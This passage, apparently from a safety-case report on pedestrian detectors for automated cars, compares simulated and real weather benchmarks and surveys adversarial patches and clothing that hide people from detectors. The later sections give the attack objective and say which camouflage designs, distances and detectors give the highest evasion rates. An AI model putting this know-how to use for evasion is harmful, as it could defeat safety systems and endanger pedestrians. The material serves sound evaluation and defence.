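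Even with good data, Burton recommends combining test counts with tests of specific weaknesses, checks that run while the car is driving, and evidence about how the developer built the model. He points out that a lower permitted failure rate requires a more exact estimate, and expects that measuring the rate directly will usually be insufficient.

### When an opponent picks the input

None of these calculations covers a pattern that an opponent has computed, and neither a larger sample nor a higher confidence level changes that.

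If a tester prints 2,995 random patterns and the detector finds the wearer of every one, the binomial limit supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the detector fails on at most 0.1% of random patterns. But a grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ patterns, so up to about 10³⁰⁰⁷ could still defeat the detector, and an attacker needs only one.

A tester could sample attacks instead of patterns. If 42 attempts to compute a pattern against the detector all fail, the tester may conclude that this method, with this much computing time, succeeds in at most 7% of attempts. This bounded claim is valid for the tester's own attack, but even an opponent who uses the same method can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

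## Whether simulated weather, noise and blur predict real performance

A confidence limit holds only for the kind of image the tester sampled. If a developer adds computer-generated fog to 1,000 clear photographs and tests the detector on them, the limit applies to computer-generated fog, but the safety case is about real fog. Developers accept this gap because testing in real bad weather takes much more work. Somebody has to wait for fog, drive through it and then label people who are hard to see, while a program can add fog to an already labelled photograph in a fraction of a second. Simulated weather is a useful substitute only if detectors do about as well in it as in real weather, or at least rank in the same order.

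### How a corruption benchmark works

Most simulated tests follow *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of simulated damage, each at five severities, to the test images of ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. It tests classifiers, which name the object in a picture.

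| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The filters change pixels in fairly simple ways.

- **Gaussian noise.** The program draws a random number for every pixel and colour channel and adds it to the value there. This imitates a camera in low light.
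- **Motion blur.** The program replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure.
- **Snow.** The program scatters bright specks, smears them in one direction and lays them over a whitened copy of the image.
- **Fog.** The program generates a random cloud pattern by filling a grid of points, repeatedly averaging neighbours and adding a random amount. It adds the pattern to the image and reduces the contrast. Every image gets its own cloud.

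The set contains neither rain nor night. The brightness filter makes images lighter, not darker, and Gaussian noise imitates only one effect of darkness.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three detection datasets, including Cityscapes, which consists of street scenes. They score a detector by its mean performance under corruption (mPC):

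mPC = (1/15) Σ over corruptions c of [ (1/5) Σ over severities s of P(c, s) ]

P(c, s) is the detector's average precision on images with corruption c at severity s. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

The mPC gives all 75 combinations equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich, by contrast, define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy when corruptions occur at roughly their real-world frequency. Drivers in Britain meet fog more often than frosted glass, so an mPC of 30% does not mean that the detector will average 30% on the road.

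Developers using either benchmark are also not supposed to train on the 15 corruptions, because the score is meant to measure how well a network copes with corruptions it has never seen. That is useful to know, but a manufacturer whose cars drive in fog should include fog in its training data. If a detector has been trained on simulated fog, a good score on simulated fog may only show that it has learned to handle that particular filter.

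### Results from 2019 to 2026

In the 2019 tests, Faster R-CNN's AP50 on a set of simple everyday photographs fell from 80.5% to 48.6%, about 60% of its original score. On Cityscapes, its AP fell from 36.4% to 12.2%, only a third of the original. Michaelis and colleagues link this larger drop to the many small objects in street scenes, which would include a pedestrian 50 metres away.

On COCO, a general photograph collection, giving Faster R-CNN the largest network tested for extracting image features raised its clean AP from 36.3% to 41.3% and its mPC from 18.2% to 23.4%. Both scores rose by about 5 points, so corruption still lowered AP by about 18 points. The rPC improved from 50% to 57% because the same loss is a smaller share of a higher score.

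Hendrycks and Dietterich had found something similar for classifiers. For each of 15 types of corruption, they divided a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network, then averaged the ratios. ResNet-50, a newer network, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 23% fewer on corrupted ones by this measure. When they counted only the errors that corruption added, the newer networks were slightly worse than AlexNet.

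Michaelis and colleagues improved detectors' performance across corruptions without training them on any corrupted images. They trained the detectors on the original photographs together with copies repainted in the textures of random paintings. The repainting made texture a poor guide to what an object was, and the detectors probably improved because they had to rely more on shape.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer detectors YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on corrupted COCO images. All four still lost accuracy steadily as the corruption became more severe. The tests included every box with a confidence above 0.001, far below any threshold a braking system would use, so the results show a general decline but can't be converted into miss rates.

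### What "severity 3" means

A claim that a detector copes with "fog up to severity 3" is incomplete even as a claim about simulated fog. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the same Fraunhofer researchers, Becker, Weiss and colleagues, collected 59 degradations from three published sets and measured how much each severity level changes an image. One of their measures is 1 − SSIM, where SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of the original and degraded images. A 1 − SSIM value of 0 means the images are identical, and higher values mean more damage.

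| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, ImageNet-C | 0.163 | 0.179 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.207 |
| Fog, camera-failure set | 0.296 | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.63 |
| Frost, ImageNet-C | 0.230 | 0.280 | 0.297 | 0.279 | 0.297 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality set | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.202 | 0.393 |

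At severity 3, the fog program in the camera-failure set does almost three times as much damage as the one in ImageNet-C. The strongest ImageNet-C fog is milder than the weakest fog in the camera-failure set. ImageNet-C fog also barely changes between severity 1 and severity 5 on this measure, and ImageNet-C frost is milder at severity 4 than at severity 3. A developer who writes "up to severity 3" without naming the program could therefore choose the one that makes the claim easiest to meet.

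Five of the 24 degradations in the image-quality set, including impulse noise and colour blocks, had no measurable effect on the pixels at any severity. Any detector would perform as well on those images as on the originals, and its developer might report this as robustness.

Converting each severity level to a measured strength would help, but different measures don't always give the same result. In the camera-failure set, fog does more damage at severity 5 than at severity 3 according to SSIM, but slightly less according to PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel. Neither measures how hard it is to find a pedestrian. Becker and colleagues make the same point and do not treat their figures as predictions of detector performance.

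Their taxonomy also sorts degradations by whether they arise in the scene, in the lens and sensor, in the camera's image processing, or in data transfer. Similar-looking images can have different causes, and a detector that copes with Gaussian blur can still fail on blur from a fast turn or a badly focused lens. The sorting is useful for a safety case because each cause has different remedies. A manufacturer can reduce blur by inspecting focus motors and shortening exposure times, but it can't prevent fog.

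The camera-failure set includes obstructed lenses, damaged sensors and faulty data cables, examples that Gauerhof and colleagues would have needed for their requirement on component failures. The set's name is a little misleading, because these failures are also simulated by software on clean photographs. Somebody would still have to show that the simulated faults resemble those of the manufacturer's own camera.

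### Pedestrians in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

The experiment by Mahin and colleagues used no simulated images. Its clear training scenes came from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and its bad-weather and night scenes from ACDC, a dataset from ETH Zurich. Their headline figure is a 62.90% drop in AP50 at night for DETR, a transformer-based detector. That AP50 is averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, and the night set contains only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For people alone, the drop was 49%.

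The table shows how much of its clear-weather AP50 on people each detector lost.

| Detector | Clear AP50 | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 53.2% | 13.0% | 27.1% | 9.0% | 41.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 62.7% | 10.4% | 24.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% |
| YOLO11m | 63.9% | 10.2% | 23.6% | 10.0% | 34.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.5% | 9.3% | 20.7% | 3.5% | 36.9% |
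| DETR | 18.7% | 11.4% | 27.3% | 1.1% | 49.1% |
| *People in test set* | *4,242* | *238* | *1,826* | *778* | *829* |

DETR's clear-weather score is so low that its training was probably unsuitable, which makes its losses weak evidence about transformer-based detectors in general. The other four detectors all lost the most at night, the second most in rain, and much less in fog and snow. Of these conditions, the standard 15 corruptions leave out only the two most harmful, night and rain.

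Relative scores can mislead here as well. Faster R-CNN retained 80% of its clear-weather score over all four classes, more than any other detector, while YOLO11m retained 75%. But YOLO11m still performed better in bad weather, with an average AP50 of 50.9% against 45.0%. A safety case needs the absolute score, because a detector that starts with a low clear-weather score can retain most of it and still perform poorly in bad weather.

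At night, 73.9% of the boxes YOLO11m labeled as people were correct, almost the same as in clear weather, but it found a smaller share of the people present. Its confidence scores also stayed about as reliable, according to a measure that compares them with how often the reported boxes are correct. That measure leaves out people the detector misses, who have no box and no confidence score, so the car can't use these scores to notice that it is missing people.

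Some of the loss may still come from the change of dataset. Testing on clear images of the same streets would separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the dataset. ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences) includes matching images of the same places in normal conditions, which could be used for this test if the people in them have been labelled.

The fog result is also the least certain of the four, because the fog set has only 238 people in 490 images. YOLO11m found 45% of them, compared with 55% in clear weather. Even if all 238 were independent, the uncertainty would be about six percentage points either way. Some probably appear in several images, which would increase the uncertainty.

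### Whether simulated and real scores agree

Michaelis and colleagues claim that better scores on their simulated corruptions go together with greater robustness to real rain, snow and fog. They tested this on two datasets. Foggy Cityscapes has simulated fog, though it is more realistic than the fog in ImageNet-C. BDD100K has real rain, snow and night scenes, and they trained only on its clear or daytime images. If they are right about the direction of improvement, a developer can use simulated tests to choose between two training methods, but a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in simulated fog could still miss a very different share in real fog.

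A more direct comparison is possible for car detectors that use laser scanners. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same detectors on simulated fog and on 442 samples of real fog from DENSE, a dataset recorded on more than 10,000 km of roads in northern Europe. None of the detectors had trained on DENSE. Two of them, DiffFusion and Focals Conv-F, combine laser scans with camera images, and the rest use laser scans alone. The figures are average precision (AP) on cars of moderate difficulty, and those for simulated fog are averaged over five severities.

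| Detector | Clear | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 84.4% | 79.5% | 13.8% |
| SECOND | 81.6% | 74.1% | 30.5% |
| DiffFusion | 85.1% | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| PointRCNN | 80.6% | 72.1% | 28.6% |
| Part-A² | 82.5% | 71.6% | 21.3% |
| PointPillars | 78.4% | 64.3% | 23.9% |
| Focals Conv-F | 85.9% | 44.6% | 4.3% |

PV-RCNN looked the most robust in simulation, where it lost only 5 points, but came second to last in real fog. The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Leaving out PV-RCNN raises it to about 0.9. Because one detector out of seven can change the result this much, the table doesn't establish how well simulated rankings predict real ones.

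The results do suggest that simulated-fog scores predicted real-fog performance better than clear-weather scores did. The rank correlation between clear-weather and real-fog scores is about −0.3, so choosing a detector by its clear-weather score would have given a worse result than choosing by its simulated-fog score. Focals Conv-F scored best of the seven detectors in clear weather and worst in both simulated and real fog. However, PV-RCNN did worse in real fog than its simulated-fog score suggested.

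The simulated scores were far too high to predict the level of performance in real fog. The detectors scored between 45% and 80% in simulated fog, but between 4% and 32% in real fog. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between simulated and real fog, but they report no results on clear scenes from DENSE, so some of the drop may come from a different laser scanner, different roads or different cars. The real fog was also thick, with a visibility of 20 to 100 metres, while the simulated average includes mild levels. DiffFusion, which came first in real fog, is He and colleagues' own method.

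Simulated tests can also be too harsh. Faster R-CNN kept only 33% of its score on the corrupted Cityscapes images, but 80% in Mahin and colleagues' test on real bad-weather images from ACDC. The comparison is loose, because the tests used different AP measures and the simulated one included heavy noise and blur that ACDC doesn't contain. Still, a developer can't assume that real performance will be at least as good as a simulated result, or that it will be worse by a fixed amount.

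A third comparison concerns a monitor that Becker and colleagues built to warn the car about bad images. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images, whether or not the detector has found anybody. SMIRK lacked such a check. Becker and colleagues score the monitor by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen degraded image a higher warning value than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%.

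The monitor scored between 96% and 97% on simulated corruptions at severity 5, depending on the detector it was attached to, but it scored lower on real weather.

| Real weather | Monitor trained without simulated weather | With simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| DENSE, dense fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| DENSE, heavy rain | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| DENSE, heavy snow | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 65.0% | 88.5% |
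| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 85.3% | 95.3% |

Training on simulated weather improved the monitor on all seven sets of real images, in some cases by a lot. This is good evidence that simulated weather teaches a network something about real weather. It is weaker evidence that simulated tests predict real scores, because a monitor that scores 97% in simulation could score anywhere from 64% to 97% on real images. The real scores are probably too high, since Becker and colleagues kept only scenes with strong, clearly visible weather and left out light drizzle and thin fog, which would be harder to recognise.

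### Simulation as a controlled experiment

A simulated test compares a clean image with a corrupted copy that shows the same people, in the same clothes and at the same distance, with the same labels. If the detector finds a woman in the clean image and misses her after the program adds noise, the noise caused the miss. Real-weather tests can hardly match this control, and Mahin and colleagues' results contain no such image pairs. A developer can also increase the simulated noise step by step and see where the detector starts to fail.

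Elastic distortion is one exception to this advantage, because it moves objects within the image but the benchmark leaves the labelled boxes where they were. A detector that draws a correct box around the shifted person can then score lower for it.

Developers can also match simulated noise and blur to a real camera fairly directly, because the amounts can be calculated from physics. Shot noise, for example, arises because light reaches the sensor in individual photons. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N, or 1% at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. A manufacturer can measure how many photons its sensor collects on an unlit road and simulate that amount of noise.

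Motion blur can also be calculated from physical quantities. Suppose a camera has 40 pixels per degree, the car turns at 20 degrees per second, and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds. The scene moves 0.2 degrees, or 8 pixels, during the exposure. A person 50 metres away would be about 85 pixels tall and perhaps 25 pixels wide, so the blur would cover a third of the body's width. If the detector still works with that much blur, the developer could claim that it works at turning speeds up to 20 degrees per second, which is more informative than a severity level. A few recordings of real turns would be enough to check whether the simulated blur looks right.

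Weather is much harder to simulate because it changes many things at once. Rain puts streaks in the air and drops on the windscreen, makes the road reflect headlights, and causes people to put up umbrellas and hoods. A filter that draws streaks reproduces only the streaks. So a simulated rain test can support the claim that streaks alone don't cause the detector to miss people, which may help an engineer find out why it fails in real rain. The test is weak support for Goal 3, which covers all corruptions that occur in the ODD.

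In a GSN diagram, a developer who wants to use results from simulated fog to support Goal 3 would need an extra claim, for instance that the detector misses no more people in real fog than in simulated fog of the same visibility. The results for PV-RCNN are a reason to test such a claim rather than assume it. They concern cars and laser scanners, and results for a camera detector might transfer better, but the developer would have to show that.

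### From severity 3 to a visibility in metres

ImageNet-C fog has no visibility in metres, because the program doesn't know how far away anything in the photograph is. A person 10 metres from the camera gets as much fog as one 50 metres away. In real fog, the light from an object fades with distance according to

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the colour a pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object in metres and β is the density of the fog. The share of contrast that survives the distance is t. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which gives

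visibility = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β

Foggy Cityscapes uses this kind of density. Michaelis and colleagues give its three levels as 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. The formula converts these into visibilities. If DENSE measures visibility in the same way, the two datasets can go into one table.

| Fog | Density β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes, light | 0.005 | 600 m | 78% |
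| Foggy Cityscapes, medium | 0.01 | 300 m | 61% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense | 0.02 | 150 m | 37% |
| DENSE, thinnest | 0.03 | 100 m | 22% |
| DENSE, thickest | 0.15 | 20 m | 0.06% |

The thickest simulated fog is still thinner than the thinnest real fog in the DENSE samples. The bounded claim in the section on sample sizes was about fog with 100 to 150 metres of visibility, which lies between the two, so a developer with both datasets would still have no results in that range. At 20 metres of visibility, no camera could see a pedestrian 50 metres away, and the only sensible claim is that the car detects the fog and slows down.

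To define "severity 3" as a visibility distance, such as 120 metres, a developer would have to replace the cloud filter with one based on this formula. The formula needs the distance to every point in the image, which a stereo camera or laser scanner can supply. It assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that daylight is the only light source, so it would not work for patchy fog or for headlights at night.

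The developer could then check the simulated fog against physical fog. DENSE also contains 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, a hall that researchers fill with artificial fog of a controlled density. In a chamber, researchers can photograph the same mannequin in clear air and then at 120 metres of visibility. The developer could add simulated fog to the clear photograph and compare how often the detector misses the mannequin in the two foggy versions. Becker and colleagues' image-quality measures would also work here, because the chamber provides the clean copy of each damaged image that they require. Photographs from the road normally lack one.

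A chamber contains few scenes and no traffic, so the developer would also need to film on some real roads, with a visibility meter beside the camera and people standing at measured distances. If the simulated and real miss rates agree at several visibilities, the developer can use simulation to estimate miss rates at the visibilities in between and to test many more people and streets than it could film in fog. If they differ by a stable amount, the developer can correct for the difference. Either result would apply only to that camera and that version of the detector. Retraining the detector on simulated fog would be a good reason to repeat the comparison, because it might lower the simulated miss rate more than the real one.

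## How well printed patches and clothing hide people from detectors

Designers of adversarial clothing also depend on simulation. They compute a pattern on digital images, but it has to work on folded cloth, in changing light, in front of a real camera. In early studies, the patterns lost much of their effect in physical tests. Newer garments lose less of it, and some also work on detectors that their designers did not use to compute the pattern. Most of the physical tests took place within 10 metres of the camera, so their results can't simply be applied to detection from a car.

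### What the attacker computes

A detector reports a person only if at least one box around that person has a confidence above the threshold. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that lowers the confidence of all these boxes. The network stays as it is, and only the scene in front of the camera changes. In simplified form, the attacker chooses the pattern p that makes this sum as small as possible:

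E[ f(x, t(p)) ] + α·V(p) + β·N(p)

- x is an image of a person.
- t is a random simulated change, such as a different angle, distance, light or set of folds in the cloth, and t(p) is the pattern after that change.
- f is the highest confidence the detector gives to any person box once the pattern is in the image.
- E is the average over many images and many random changes.
- V measures how abruptly neighbouring colours differ. Printers and cameras lose fine detail, so smooth patterns survive better.
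- N measures how far the colours are from those a printer can produce.
- α and β set how much smoothness and printability count.

The average covers only the conditions the attacker simulated. A pattern computed for people 4 metres away may well fail at 30 metres, but that failure would be little evidence of how a pattern computed for 30 metres would perform.

The detector's threshold also matters. Suppose pattern A lowers the confidence to 0.1 from the front but leaves it at 0.8 from the side, while pattern B lowers it to 0.4 from both directions. The averages are 0.45 and 0.40, so B does better on average. At a threshold of 0.5, B hides the wearer from both directions, while A hides them only from the front. At a threshold of 0.3, A still hides them from the front, but B doesn't hide them from either direction.

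In all the studies below, calculating the pattern requires access to a detector's internal workings, because the computer has to work out how each small change to the pattern would affect the detector's confidence. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box test, they try the finished pattern on a detector that was not used in the calculation. If the pattern still works, they say it transfers.

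### From a cardboard square to whole outfits

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a pattern for a cardboard square of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. They tested it against YOLOv2, an early YOLO model, by pasting the pattern into photographs of pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs when they had the best pattern, and 87% when they had a square of random noise. They also filmed a printed version and thought it worked quite well if the person held it in the right place, but they give no success rate for it.

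An adversarial pattern is harder to make work on a T-shirt than on cardboard because the shirt wrinkles. For *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues filmed people walking in shirts printed with a checkerboard, measured how the squares moved, and simulated these distortions when designing their pattern. Its attack success rate against YOLOv2 was 74% on digital images and 57% on a real shirt. A pattern designed without simulating the folds reached 37% on a real shirt, and the 2019 cardboard pattern printed on a shirt reached 18%.

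The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees from the front. At 30 degrees its success dropped sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. That makes it a poor way to hide from a car at a crossing, where pedestrians are mostly side-on to the camera.

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues computed a repeating texture in which any section of the cloth should work by itself. Three people wore the clothes and turned slowly 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Larger garments worked better. Against YOLOv2, the attack success rate averaged over nine thresholds was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothes in random colours. The rate was close to 100% from the front and back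 but lower from the side, where the camera saw less of the cloth.

These textures are conspicuous. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), by several of the same researchers, replaced them with patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage. *AdvTiles* (August 2026) also aims for a natural look, but builds its camouflage from small tiles and computes both the tiles and their arrangement. The researchers rendered a simulated person in front of backgrounds from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, altered to show sun, rain, dusk and night. Its average ASR over several detectors was 86.2%. The table shows results on rendered images against one of these detectors, YOLOv5. It includes AdvReal, another recent patch, and shows some patterns both in original form and repeated over all the clothes.

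| Pattern | Original form | Repeated over the clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard patch, 2019 | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| Repeating texture, 2022 | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| Camouflage, 2023 | 73.6% | |
| *AdvTiles* | 97.5% | |
| Random camouflage | 12.8% | |

The 2019 patch did no better than random camouflage. It had hidden about three quarters of the people in the 2019 test, but that test used an older detector and always placed the pattern squarely on the body. The right-hand column suggests that covering the whole outfit matters more than using the newest method, since the 2022 texture and AdvReal come within a point of *AdvTiles* when they cover the whole outfit. The main advance in the 2026 work is therefore that clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage can now be about as effective as clothing that looks very odd. This makes it less safe to assume that other road users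 or police would notice an attacker's clothes.

The researchers also had the clothes made and filmed them indoors and outdoors beside the 2023 camouflage and ordinary camouflage. The new clothes kept their high success rate at most viewing angles, while the 2023 design's results varied widely with the angle. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of wearers or the filming distance for this trial.

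### Staying hidden for a whole video

An attack success rate (ASR) of 90% could mean that the detector misses each person in nine frames out of ten, or that it misses nine people out of ten in every frame and always detects the tenth. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, measured both kinds of success. They designed a shirt, trousers and hat using simulated videos of a walking person, with software that models how cloth moves. They gave extra weight to the frames in which the detector's confidence was highest.

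The attack targeted YOLOv3, which failed to detect the person in 94.7% of frames in rendered videos and 86.2% of frames in real ones. (The 86.2% matches the *AdvTiles* average by coincidence.) The person stayed hidden for the whole video in 73.6% of the rendered videos but only 39.6% (19 of 48) of the real ones.

The frames in these results are also correlated. Each real video had about 180 frames, and if the detector had missed the person independently in 86.2% of them, a video with no detections would practically never have occurred.

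Success on individual frames is also a poor guide to success over a whole video. In a version of the clothes that Zhou and colleagues optimised frame by frame, the real garments hid the wearer in 71.3% of frames but in only 2 of 48 complete videos. Without the hat, success on real frames fell from 86.2% to 61.7%, probably because the detector relies heavily on the head.

### Reading an attack success rate

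The percentages in these studies come from different tests.

| Study | Confidence threshold | Who or what carried the pattern | Distance from camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 0.4 | People in photographs, pattern pasted in | Varied |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.7 | Actors walking beside others in normal clothes | Varied |
| Hu, Huang and colleagues | Average over 0.1 to 0.9 | Three people turning on the spot | 2 m |
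| Zhou and colleagues | 0.3 | Walkers in 48 short videos | 3 m at the start |

A high threshold helps the attacker. In Xu and colleagues' test, correctly marking the wearer with a confidence of 0.65 still counted as a failure for the detector. An average over thresholds may not show how well an attack works against a particular system. If the detector always gives a wearer a confidence of 0.45, it finds that person at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 and misses them from 0.5 to 0.9. The average ASR is five out of nine, or 56%, but a braking system with a threshold of 0.3 would find the person every time and one with a threshold of 0.5 never would. A manufacturer needs the ASR and the number of false alarms at the threshold its own system uses.

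ASR also counts people whom the detector would have missed anyway. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in their digital test by counting a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in normal clothes. A comparison with a harmless pattern does much the same job. If b is the miss rate with the harmless pattern, and everybody missed with that pattern would also be missed with the adversarial one, the share of otherwise detectable people that the attack hides is

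(ASR − b) / (1 − b)

The distance test in *AdvTiles*, also on rendered images, shows how much this can change.

| Distance | ASR, *AdvTiles* | ASR, random camouflage | Share hidden by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 95% |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 93% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 90% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 60% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 42% |

At 9 metres, the detector still found more than half of the people it would otherwise have found. The 2019 patch was less effective than random camouflage at every distance, but its ASR rose from 1.4% at 3 metres to 28.1% at 9 metres. The increase came from the detector missing more small figures, not from the patch working better.

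Zhou and colleagues compared their clothes with four earlier attacks but not with ordinary clothes. The weakest of these hid people in 7.3% of frames at a camera elevation of 40 degrees and in 52.5% at 70 degrees, which suggests that the detector has trouble with people seen from steeply above, whatever they wear. The camera angle may also explain part of the 94.7% for the new clothes.

Comparisons between methods are unreliable too. The 2023 camouflage scored 73.6% in the *AdvTiles* test and 40.8% in the test by Zhou and colleagues, who used a different detector and a raised camera. Both groups of testers had a competing method. Both numbers are correct, but finding out how dangerous the camouflage is to a particular car would require testing it on that car's detector.

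Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that attack success rates from filmed tests can't be compared fairly, because posture, lighting and the position of the patch change between videos. They put a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities, in a room with controlled lighting, and showed one pattern after another on it. For each pattern they recorded the detector's average confidence, with a blank screen and random noise as controls. This is a much better way to compare patterns, but a screen gives off its own light and never wrinkles, so the results don't directly apply to clothes.

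Bagley and colleagues computed a pattern with larger areas of uniform colour to counter the loss of effect with distance. From further away, each camera pixel covers more of the pattern and mixes its colours, which destroys fine detail. On digital images, the new pattern lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 16%, compared with 25% for the 2019 patch and 92% for a random one. On the cardboard figures, it beat the 2019 patch at most distances from 2 to 9 metres. Its effect still tended to shrink with distance, and the results varied erratically for reasons the researchers could only partly explain. In trials with real people, moving or turning the patch usually let the detector find the person again.

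A few wearers are enough to show that an attack works. If a detector missed no more than 7% of the people in a certain garment, three independently chosen wearers would all go undetected at most about once in 3,000 trials. Showing that the detector reliably detects people in the garment takes far more wearers, and three can't represent children, wheelchair users or people with a bag over the pattern.

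### Detectors the attacker has not seen

A car maker's network is normally secret, so an outsider would have to compute a pattern on a public detector and hope that it transfers. In the early studies it mostly didn't. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Xu and colleagues' shirt had an ASR of only 10% to 13% on digital images when they computed the pattern on one detector and tested it on the other. When they computed a single pattern against both detectors at once, it reached 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN. An attacker can therefore prepare for several detectors, though with a weaker effect on each, but this test did not measure the effect on a detector left out of the calculation.

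Hu, Huang and colleagues described the transfer of their texture to detectors it wasn't computed on as "not very good", but clothes that Zhou and colleagues computed only on YOLOv3 worked on four other detectors.

| Detector | Frames hidden, rendered videos | Frames hidden, real clothes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
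| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

On rendered videos, the transformer-based Deformable DETR was almost as vulnerable as the detector the attack targeted. With real clothes, it was 23 percentage points less vulnerable, though it still missed people in 62.8% of frames. Digital tests therefore seem to overstate how well attacks transfer between detectors.

How well a single pattern transfers also varies a lot between detectors. In a digital test in *AdvTiles*, a camouflage computed on YOLOv8 had an ASR of 97.2% on FCOS, 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26. Bagley and colleagues' patch lowered AP to 34% on the smallest YOLOv5 model but only to 78% on the largest, where a random patch gave 88%. They also tried their patches on unseen detectors in the physical tests, and write that the results were "not good enough to be reported".

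This last result and the 62.8% to 84.1% for real clothes in the table both appeared in November 2025. The result from Bagley and colleagues shows only that one kind of patch, computed on one old detector, did not transfer to a few others. It does not establish that keeping a car's network secret protects the car against outsiders.

It is still uncertain how well any of these patterns would work against a vehicle's detector. Thys, Xu and Hu and their respective colleagues all attacked detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. Detectors trained on the same images may share weaknesses that a car maker's detector lacks. One of Thys and colleagues' patches worked by making the detector report a teddy bear, which is one of COCO's object classes. They expected it to transfer less well to detectors without that class, which a car maker has little reason to include. But a car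 maker's training images also show people in ordinary clothes on ordinary streets, so its detector probably shares some weaknesses with those trained on COCO.

### From a test camera to a moving car

The physical tests partly resemble driving. Hu, Huang and colleagues placed their camera 1.38 metres above the ground, about as high as a car's rear-view mirror. Zhou and colleagues' videos last about 3 seconds, the time a car at 60 km/h takes to cover 50 metres, but they filmed from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres, like a surveillance camera. None of the researchers report filming from a moving car.

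Distances in metres are misleading here because the cameras and image sizes differ, so it is better to compare how tall a person appears in the image. Several studies shrank their images to 416 by 416 pixels. If such an image covers a vertical angle of 60 degrees, a person 1.75 metres tall is 210 pixels high at 3 metres and 70 pixels high at 9 metres. In the car camera that Feifel and colleagues describe, a person has those heights at about 20 and 60 metres.

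On this assumption, the 3 to 9 metres tested in *AdvTiles* would cover the distances at which a car has to start braking. A pedestrian 50 metres from the car would look about as tall as one 7.5 metres from the test camera, where the camouflage had an ASR of 71.8%, compared with 30.1% for random camouflage. For a pedestrian 20 metres away, the ASR would be about 96%.

This is only a rough guide, because the real angle of the simulated camera may be different, and a car's detector may itself work on a reduced image, which would make the person smaller. There is also more haze over 50 metres of road than over 7, and the car's movement blurs the pattern. Printed cloth may lose more of its effect in these conditions than a rendered image does. Xu and colleagues' shirt had an attack success rate of 64% indoors and 47% outdoors.

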